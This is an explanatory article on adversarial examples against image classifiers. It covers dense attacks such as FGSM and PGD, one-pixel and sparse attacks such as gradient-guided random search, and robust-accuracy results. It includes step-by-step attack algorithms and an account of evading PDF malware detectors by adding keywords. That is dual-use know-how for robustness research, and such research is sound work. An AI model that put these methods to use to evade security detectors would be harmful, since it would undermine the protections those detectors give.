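# Small-perturbation adversarial examples: why changing a few inputs can fool a trained model

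## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as a small change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount to make a machine learning model's output wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, a person sees the same panda in the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier labels the original "panda" and the copy "gibbon". Researchers have also built adversarial examples for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and models that work on financial records.

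A change to an input can be small in two ways, which people often treat as the same. An attacker can change almost every number in the input by a tiny amount, or change only a few numbers, perhaps by a lot. A model that fails on one kind of change may not fail on the other, so it matters which kind an experiment tested.

An adversarial example changes the input to a trained model, not the training data or the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack. Poisoning is a separate attack in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In poisoning, "a few data points" means a few training records.

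### What the model computes

A trained model is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 input values, one brightness per pixel, and a colour picture has three values per pixel. A row of a loan table and the last sixty closing prices of a share are also lists of numbers.

A classifier turns its inputs into one score per class. In neural networks, a final step called softmax usually converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). People read that number as the model's confidence. A forecaster, or regression model, returns a quantity instead, such as tomorrow's price. Its output changes gradually as the inputs change, whereas a classifier's label stays the same until it switches abruptly,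 so somebody has to decide what counts as a wrong forecast, such as one that is off by more than 5% or has the wrong sign.

Each possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per input value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the regions meet. An adversarial example is close to a correctly classified input but on the wrong side of the boundary.

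A toy classifier with five input values makes this concrete. Let the input be x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40, 0.70) and let the score be

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 3x₄ + x₅ + 0.20.

A positive score means "accept" and a negative score "reject", so the boundary is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0. This input scores 0.05, so the model barely accepts it. We assume that decision is correct.

The gradient with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per input value. Each slope is how fast the score changes when that value rises and the others stay fixed. In the toy model, the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, −3, 1). An attacker who wants a rejection can use it to find which way to change each value and which values affect the score most. For example, raising x₄ lowers the score three times as fast as raising x₂ does. In a neural network, the slopes depend on the current input values, but they take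 little computation. Training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how the error depends on each parameter. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and carries the same calculation back to the input.

### The definition

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. An adversarial example is then

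x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is the limit the attacker must stay within. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses essentially this statement. Most papers also require x′ to be a valid input, so a brightness value must stay between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't guarantee that the correct label of x′ is still y, so researchers choose an ε small enough that, in their judgement, a picture of a panda still shows a panda after the change.

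The condition f(x′) ≠ y describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t beforehand and needs f(x′) = t. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly with a thousand, since some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

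Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the model, including its parameters and gradients. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test models against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. This attacker has to either estimate the gradients from many queries or train a surrogate model and attack that instead. According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

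### Three measures of size

Most papers measure the size of a change in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm" (strictly a count) is the number of input values that changed. Here are three perturbations of the five-number input, with the toy model's new score for each.

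| Perturbation δ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value a little: (−0.01, +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01) | 0.01 | 0.022 | 5 | −0.025 |
| One value a lot: (0, 0, 0, +0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −1.45 |
| Two values a little: (−0.02, 0, 0, +0.02, 0) | 0.02 | 0.028 | 2 | −0.05 |

All three changes turn "accept" into "reject", but they break different limits. Under ℓ∞ ≤ 0.01, the attacker can change all five values by up to 0.01 each, so only the top row is allowed. Under ℓ0 ≤ 1, the attacker can change one value by any amount, so only the middle row is allowed. If both kinds of limit apply, with at most two values changed and each by at most 0.02, only the bottom row is allowed.

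In the ℓ2 column, a change spread over five values and a change confined to two have almost the same size, so an ℓ2 limit alone does not force an attacker to concentrate the change in a few values. Attacks under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits usually produce dense perturbations, which change most or all input values, while an ℓ0 limit produces sparse ones. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first decade, makes the same distinction between dense and sparse attacks.

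Units can make a change look smaller or larger than it is. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so a one-pixel change can alter three input values. An ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files is the same limit as about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale that many papers use.

### The discoveries of 2013 and 2014

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker could follow gradients to defeat much more complicated models.

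One group from computer security, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013. Their method starts from a malicious file, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the detector's score, pulls the result back if it exceeds the allowed distance, and repeats until the score stops falling. The detectors read about 100 input values, each counting how often a keyword occurs in the file. Attacks in real settings usually face a combination of limits. Here, removing a keyword tends to corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise counts, could not raise any count above 100, and could make only a limited number of additions in total.

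Biggio and colleagues found that five to ten keyword additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until that keyword reached its cap. Ten additions could therefore change only one input value out of a hundred. Neural networks were harder to fool at first because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, which gave the attack almost no gradient to follow. The attack succeeded against them too once the researchers added a term that moved the file towards typical harmless ones.

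The other group worked on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces it while keeping every pixel in its valid range, whereas the definition above fixes a limit on the change and looks for a wrong label. Solving their problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. For every network they studied, it succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that were hard to see. In one set, photographs of quite different things were all classified as "ostrich" after the changes.

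They also compared these changes with random noise to test whether the networks were simply fragile. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, an average adversarial distortion of 0.065 made one small network misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. Even at a standard deviation of 1, where the digits were hardly readable, accuracy in their illustration was still 51%. The failures therefore depend on the direction of the change as well as its size. In the toy model, there are 32 ways to move all five values up or down by exactly 0.01, and only four of them flip the label. When the signs are chosen at random, some changes usually raise the score while others lower it, so they offset each other.

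A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss, which training minimizes and which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. θ is the model's parameters, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker runs the model on x, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get one slope per input value. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1, moves the corresponding input value by ε in that direction, and clips any values outside the valid range. The top row of the table above is an FGSM step with ε = 0.01.

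The attack discards the sizes of the gradient's entries and keeps only their signs because of the ℓ∞ limit. If each value can move by up to ε independently, and the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, the attacker gains most by moving every value the full amount. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, so the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula for a targeted attack, in which the sign in front of ε changes: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)). This lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label t.

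The panda example comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The step was about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow later added in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was made to the more precise numbers inside the computer and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture.

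The panda example shows that very small changes to very many input values can fool a classifier. FGSM changes essentially every input value, and a GoogLeNet input has about 150,000 of them. Attacks that change only a few pixels need different methods, and the claim that they can fool a classifier needs separate evidence.

The same paper also reports error rates, which are stronger evidence than a single picture. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is not a tiny change, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that each MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

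### Stronger attacks and robust accuracy

FGSM relies on the slope at the starting point for the whole length of the step. A neural network's loss curves, so the slope may be misleading by the time the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, α is the length of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the limit to the nearest point inside it. For example, under an ℓ∞ limit with ε = 0.03, if an input value began at 0.40 and a step carries it to 0.44, the projection sets it back to 0.43. The attack usually begins at a random point within the limit, and the attacker can rerun it from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

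In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Isolated perturbations that are far worse could still exist where gradients do not lead.

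Their results also show how to interpret robust accuracy, the usual score in this field. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly both before and after an attack. They trained one network to resist attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD with the same limit. The score was lower under PGD because FGSM had missed some adversarial examples. PGD may have missed others, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

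Papers sometimes instead report an attack's success rate, which is the share of pictures the network originally got right that it gets wrong after the attack. Out of 1,000 pictures, this network would get about 873 right before the attack and 458 after twenty steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy is 46%, and the attack's success rate is about 48% (415 of 873). The two figures are close here by coincidence, since a stronger attack lowers robust accuracy and raises the success rate.

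Weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, so *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. One of its standard limits is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, and not everyone accepts that this is small. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at this setting alters images so heavily that even simple detection programs catch nearly all of them. The objection has some force against using the benchmark to predict real attacks, but less as a claim about what people can see, because a program can detect patterns that people do not notice. Detection is also not a dependable defence. According to NIST, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 how to evade ten detection methods.

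The limit ε stops being meaningful once it exceeds half the brightness range. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Below that point, the choice of ε is a judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the set of permitted changes "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

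## How few pixels must change to fool an image classifier?

The change that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon altered nearly all of about 150,000 input values. By contrast, an attacker under an ℓ0 limit can change only a few pixels, but can give each one any colour. On very small pictures, changing one pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. On larger pictures with 50,176 pixels, changing 50 well-chosen ones now fools an ordinary classifier in almost every case.

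### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed the attacker a single pixel. Their attacker sees the probability that the network gives each class but not its gradients, so this is a black-box attack. A one-pixel change consists of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion such changes, which is too many to try one by one. The researchers therefore used differential evolution, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

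1. Draw 400 candidate changes with random positions and colours.
2. Make 400 new candidates, each by combining three randomly chosen existing ones.
3. Apply each new candidate to the picture, run the network, and compare the result with that of one older candidate. Keep whichever gives the chosen wrong label the higher probability.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, stopping early if the wrong label's probability passes 50%.

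In the best-known result from Su and colleagues' paper, changing one pixel fooled a network on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 pictures. This is the average for three convolutional networks, which process a picture by scanning it in small patches. The individual rates were 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53%. For each picture, they tried to make the network choose each of the nine wrong labels, and counted a success if any attempt worked.

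Those pictures came from a larger set on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, rather than from the original CIFAR-10 test set. The Kaggle set includes rotated, clipped and blurred copies and pictures with a few random bad pixels. The latest version of the paper also reports results for the original test set, where the rates for the same three types of network are only 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%.

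Su and colleagues suggest that the success rate dropped in the second experiment because the original pictures are cleaner, so the networks classify them more accurately and confidently. But the experiments differed in other ways. The second used only correctly classified pictures, while the Kaggle experiment included pictures that the networks misread and took each network's own output as the correct label. Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks. No experiment separates these causes, but the way successes were counted explains little of the drop. On the original set, trying all nine wrong labels gave success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to those for a direct untargeted attack.

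Many of the Kaggle pictures also seem to have been close to a decision boundary to begin with, since random changes to single pixels fooled two of the networks on 49.70% and 41.72% of them, though the third on only 15.57%. The range of 23% to 35% is therefore the better estimate for clean pictures. Later work doesn't always distinguish between the two sets of pictures. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the success rate on CIFAR-10 as up to 68% without mentioning Kaggle.

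Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early deep network, on 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Altering one pixel out of about 51,500 changed the label on 16.04% of them. AlexNet was easy to fool, with an accuracy of only 57.26%, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was just 22.91%. But the researchers gave the attack no more attempts than on CIFAR-10, although the photographs had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

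In the Kaggle experiment, the pixel itself changed a great deal, with an average change of between 123 and 145 in each colour channel on a scale that runs to 255. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against one network from 68.71% to 86.53%.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, repeated the attack on a ResNet, a deeper type of convolutional network, and counted only pictures that it had classified correctly. The attack succeeded in 318 of 1,000 trials, within the range for the original test set. When they moved a successful change to a random position, it almost never worked, but it often worked when they moved it to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. They concluded that the weak spot is a small patch of the picture that the network processes together, not a particular pixel.

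They also traced the change through the network by subtracting each layer's output for the altered picture from its output for the original. The difference starts as a small spot and spreads. In one successful attack, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. This explains how one pixel can affect the output, but not which pixels will change the label. In one failed attack, the difference spread just as strongly, but the network's confidence in the correct label fell only from 100% to 99%.

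Researchers have also tried one-pixel attacks on medical images. In one study reviewed by Morshed and colleagues, the attack fooled a breast cancer classifier on 91% of image patches that showed dividing cells. Getting the classifier to label a normal patch as having dividing cells was harder. The pixels in successful attacks were often yellow, white or black. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and warn against ranking their success rates, because the studies used different networks, images and search settings.

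### Searching for a set of pixels

An attacker who changes more than one pixel has to find a combination that works. There are about nine trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 1,024, before choosing any colours. Attacks differ mainly in how they use the gradient to narrow the search.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, measures how strongly each input value affects the class scores, then changes the most useful values one after another. In an example from Su and colleagues, it altered about 4% of the pixels, enough for a person to notice. SparseFool, from 2019, treats the decision boundary near the picture as flat and looks for a way to cross it by changing few pixels.

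A newer method, σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. The count has no useful gradient because it jumps by 1 as soon as another value changes. Like SparseFool, σ-zero looks for the smallest successful change instead of working within a fixed number of pixels.

Two other attacks start from a fixed number of pixels to change, usually written k. Sparse PGD adapts projected gradient descent by replacing the yes-or-no choice of each pixel with a continuous weight. It alternates between gradient steps on the weights and on the colours, and draws a new set of pixels if progress stalls. Sparse-RS (sparse random search) uses no gradients. It swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if it moves the network closer to a mistake.

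The usual test, sparse-AutoAttack, runs two variants of sparse PGD and then Sparse-RS on each picture, and counts the attack as successful if any of the three fools the classifier. It uses all three because each fails badly on some networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) investigates why and combines the useful parts in a single attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS).

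### Why the gradient misleads when a pixel changes a lot

All these attacks repeatedly try a change, then keep or discard it. Sparse PGD keeps every change, so it depends on the gradient correctly predicting what each change will do. Under a small ℓ∞ limit, the input stays close enough to the original for the gradient to be fairly reliable. A sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white in a single step, and the gradient may be quite different by the end of that step.

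The paper puts a bound on the error. Let the margin m be the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so that the attack has succeeded once m is negative. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, v the change to that pixel, and C the number of colour channels. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by ⟨g, v⟩, the sum over channels of slope times change. The true change Δm satisfies

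|Δm − ⟨g, v⟩| ≤ λC/2,

where λ is a limit on how fast the gradient can vary as that pixel changes. A prediction is therefore safe only if it is large compared with the curvature. Measurements show that it often isn't. Before the thousandth step of a search, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist dense changes. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is useless or worse.

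Random search avoids this problem because it checks every move. In an idealised example from the paper, a picture has 1,024 pixels, the attacker may change 20, and the attack needs any ten of 50 helpful pixels. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every proposal, it succeeds about once in 70 million steps. If it makes random swaps and keeps only the ones that help, it needs about 300 steps on average. But random search also ignores the gradient when it is informative.

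### How gradient-guided random search works

GRS lets the gradient suggest pixels but accepts a swap only after running the network on the result. It is a white-box attack and proceeds as follows:

1. Give k randomly chosen pixels random colours. Run the network on this picture, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, predict how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its most damaging colour. For every changed pixel, predict how much its change is contributing.
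3. Draw several unchanged pixels to add, with a mild preference for high predictions. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that contribute little.
4. Set the red, green and blue values of each new pixel to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the network on the new picture. Keep the swap if the margin fell, and otherwise return to the previous picture. After a failed swap, leave the pixels involved out of further proposals until another swap succeeds or too few pixels remain.
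6. Stop when the network gives a wrong label, or after 10,000 steps.

The prediction for an unchanged pixel i in step 2 is

Φᵢ = Σ_c max(−g_ic(1 − x_ic), g_ic x_ic),

where x_ic is the pixel's present value in channel c and g_ic is the slope there. Take a grey-scale pixel with a brightness of 0.3. If the slope is +2, the attacker does best to darken it to 0, which should lower the margin by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the slope is −2, the attacker should brighten it to 1, for a predicted fall of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A colour pixel's prediction is the sum over its three channels.

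The different preferences in step 3 are based on measurements of which predictions are reliable. GRS first rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving each pixel a value z. It then draws pixels to add with probability proportional to exp(z/4), and pixels to restore with probability proportional to exp(z), where z is high for pixels that contribute little. A z of 2 therefore makes a pixel about 1.6 times as likely as an average one to be drawn for addition, or 7.4 times as likely to be drawn for restoration.

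On ImageNet, the pixels predicted to be most useful to add are often the worst choices. For two networks trained against dense changes, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. Predictions about removing pixels were much more accurate. On the four ImageNet networks trained this way, their rank correlation with the true effects was 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for predictions about adding.

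The number of pixels in each swap starts at 80% of k and shrinks during the search, so late steps replace only one or two. Checking each swap with the network matters more than any other part of the design. When GRS accepted every proposed swap instead, the attack became much weaker, and robust accuracy on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 changed pixels rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

### How many pixels it takes

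The first table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell gives the result for GRS, followed by the result for sparse-AutoAttack in brackets. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The letters distinguish networks of the same design. XCiT is a transformer, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to one another.

| Network | Trained against | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
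|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 A | nothing | 17.2 (17.6) | 3.3 (2.6) | 0.9 (0.3) |
| ResNet-18 | dense changes, ℓ∞ | 10.5 (11.4) | 4.0 (4.2) | 1.3 (1.3) |
| ResNet-50 B | dense changes, ℓ∞ | 20.3 (19.1) | 7.7 (7.6) | 3.0 (3.7) |
| ResNet-50 C | dense changes, ℓ∞ | 16.9 (16.9) | 6.7 (7.6) | 3.4 (4.6) |
| XCiT-S12 | dense changes, ℓ∞ | 44.6 (46.1) | 26.4 (28.4) | 14.5 (14.7) |

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* that a standard ResNet-50 labels 766 of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly with no attack. Changing 20 pixels (0.04% of the picture) makes it mislabel roughly 78% of those 766. Changing 50 pixels raises this to 96%, and changing 100 pixels (0.2%) raises it to 99%. These percentages exclude pictures that the network misread before the attack, because counting them would slightly exaggerate the attack's effect.

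The second table covers CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels. It shows each member of sparse-AutoAttack separately, then all three combined.

| Network | Trained against | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD, projected | Sparse PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | nothing | 5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
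| PreAct ResNet-18 | dense, ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18 | dense, ℓ∞ | 20 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| WideResNet A | dense, ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet B | dense, ℓ∞ | 20 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| XCiT-S12 | dense, ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.7 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | dense, ℓ2 | 20 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | dense, ℓ2 | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
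| WideResNet C | dense, ℓ2 | 20 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| WideResNet D | dense, ℓ2 | 20 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (sAT) | sparse | 20 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 (sTRADES) | sparse | 20 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |

On the standard network, changing five pixels (0.5% of the picture) reduces robust accuracy to 6.0%, and changing ten reduces it to 0.1%. The σ-zero attack is much less effective on the same network, where changing five pixels leaves robust accuracy at 26.7%. This is partly because σ-zero tries to minimise the number of changed values rather than search within a fixed number of pixels.

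ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, but an attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of them to fool a classifier. This may be partly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are many more wrong labels the classifier could output.

Training against dense changes gives a network some protection against very sparse ones, but almost none once 30 pixels are changed. When an earlier version of GRS changed five pixels, robust accuracy was 45.2% for the PreAct ResNet-18 trained under an ℓ∞ limit and 59.6% for the ResNet-18 trained under an ℓ2 limit, compared with about 6% for the standard network. With ten pixels changed, the two figures fell to 22.5% and 32.1%. With 30 pixels changed, about 3% of the picture, they fell to 0.4% and 0.5%.

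### Why one attack is not enough

The last row of the second table shows that testing a network with only one attack can be misleading. With 20 pixels changed, the sTRADES network has a robust accuracy of 84.0% under projected sparse PGD, which would make it look very resistant, but only 58.0% under GRS. So for roughly a quarter of all the test pictures, GRS found a 20-pixel change that fools the network and that projected sparse PGD missed.

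The network sTRADES was trained on examples made with sparse PGD. On sTRADES and the related network sAT, using the gradient to choose which pixels to add is worse than choosing at random, because the pixels it ranks highest tend to help the attacker less than others do. Sparse PGD still follows the gradient and gets stuck. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, reaches 61.4%.

Sparse-RS is the weaker attack on other networks. When 50 pixels change, the ImageNet XCiT has a robust accuracy of 40.3% under Sparse-RS and 30.5% under projected sparse PGD. A researcher who used only one of these attacks would have ranked some networks wrongly.

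GRS does better on both, but it doesn't fully replace the other attacks. Across 18 main comparisons (all the CIFAR-10 rows, and the ImageNet networks with 50 pixels), it was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight and significantly weaker on one, the ResNet-18 trained under an ℓ2 limit. Even on sTRADES, sparse-AutoAttack succeeded on 33 of 2,000 pictures where GRS failed. Counting a picture as fooled if either attack succeeds lowers robust accuracy to 56.3%. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps lowers it to 55.3%, and a better search could lower these numbers further.

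It is also unclear why GRS works as well as it does on sTRADES. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports no advantage from using the gradient in any of its measurements of single moves on that network. Yet GRS beats gradient-free Sparse-RS there by 3.4 percentage points, and removing GRS's gradient-based parts weakens it.

GRS is at least faster than the combination. On CIFAR-10, it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 pictures on one graphics processor, while running all three members of sparse-AutoAttack in full took 527 to 699 seconds.

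### Few changes or faint changes

In all the results in the two tables, the changed pixels could take any value. GRS sets every channel of a changed pixel to 0 or 1, so it uses only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. Fifty such dots cover very little of a photograph, but a viewer may well be able to see them. The experiments therefore show that changing very few pixels can fool a classifier, but not that it can be done by changing those pixels only very slightly.

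Some attacks limit both the number and the size of the changes. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Croce and Hein tried to make sparse changes harder to see. As Shirian and colleagues describe it, the method allows larger changes where nearby pixels vary more. An altered pixel stands out less in grass than in a clear sky. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces an attack that reduces the number of changed pixels or groups of pixels while controlling how much each pixel changes.

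Shirian and colleagues measured the trade-off between how many input values change and how much each one changes. They fixed the total change using the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all input values. On ImageNet the total was 20, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this total by moving 20 values across their full range or thousands of values slightly. The researchers then capped the change to any single value and lowered the cap step by step, rerunning the attack under each cap.

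Across 18 combinations of attack, network and picture set, all with ordinary networks, a cap of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the original success rate. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%. In exchange, the attacks had to use more values. To measure this, the researchers calculated an effective number of changed values,

S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

S is 1 when the whole change falls on one value and 5 when it is spread evenly over five. The median increase in S was 177%, so the change typically covered nearly three times as many values.

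The trade-off was steeper on an ImageNet ResNet-50. For perturbations with the same total change, a cap of 4/255 reduced the typical largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 but raised the effective number of changed values from about 215 to about 1,770. That is about 1% of the picture's 150,528 input values, but far more than the 50 pixels, or 150 values, that GRS has to change when it can use any colour. The two experiments used different limits and attacks, so they don't measure the trade-off exactly, but both fit the expectation that fainter changes have to be more numerous.

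Weakening a strong perturbation is a poor way to make a faint one. Shirian and colleagues took finished perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network and clipped every change to 16/255. One attack then succeeded only 3.83% of the time, compared with 91.94% when its search was held to that cap from the start. For a second attack, the rates were 46.72% and 92.21%. The successful faint perturbations used more values, and different ones, than the clipped perturbations.

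The trade-off was less favourable on some networks trained to resist attacks. On an XCiT trained against dense changes, one of the two attacks kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Such training may block the faint, widespread changes that a cap forces on the attacker, which would explain the result. But the other attack remained effective under caps on the same networks, so part of the difference may come from how well each attack searches.

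### Newer vision models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues searched for one-pixel studies up to February 2026 and found very few on transformers, and virtually no standardised measurements on the image encoders in multimodal models such as CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. They caution that this gap does not show whether newer models are more robust or more vulnerable.

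Experiments that change more than one pixel have included transformers, and they suggest that transformers are somewhat more resistant. With 20 pixels changed on CIFAR-10, the GRS attack left the XCiT transformer with 8.5% robust accuracy, compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for the four convolutional networks trained under the same type of limit. The gap was much larger on ImageNet, where the transformer kept 44.6% and the convolutional networks 10.5% to 20.3%. The networks also differ in their training and in their accuracy before the attack, so the transformer design may not explain the difference.

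Shirian and colleagues compared two networks that had no special training. With the same total change and no cap, their three attacks succeeded on 86% to 90% of the pictures that an ImageNet ResNet-50 had classified correctly, but on only 64% to 76% for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. Some of that gap came from poor searching. One attack succeeded on 63.5% of the transformer's pictures with no cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that would have worked.

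Pixel counts from ResNets and XCiT can't be applied directly to a vision-language model. These networks all choose from a fixed list of labels, while a vision-language model answers in words, so an experimenter first has to decide which changes in its answer count as errors.

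## Why can changing a few numbers out of many be enough?

An attacker can fool an ordinary image classifier by changing 50 well-chosen pixels out of 50,176, or by changing all of them very faintly. Researchers have proposed several geometric explanations, most of which cover faint changes to every value. Only some extend to large changes to a few values.

### Small effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts all n values by ε, each in the direction that pushes the score toward a wrong answer, the score moves by ε × n × the average size of the weights. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single value moves by more than ε.

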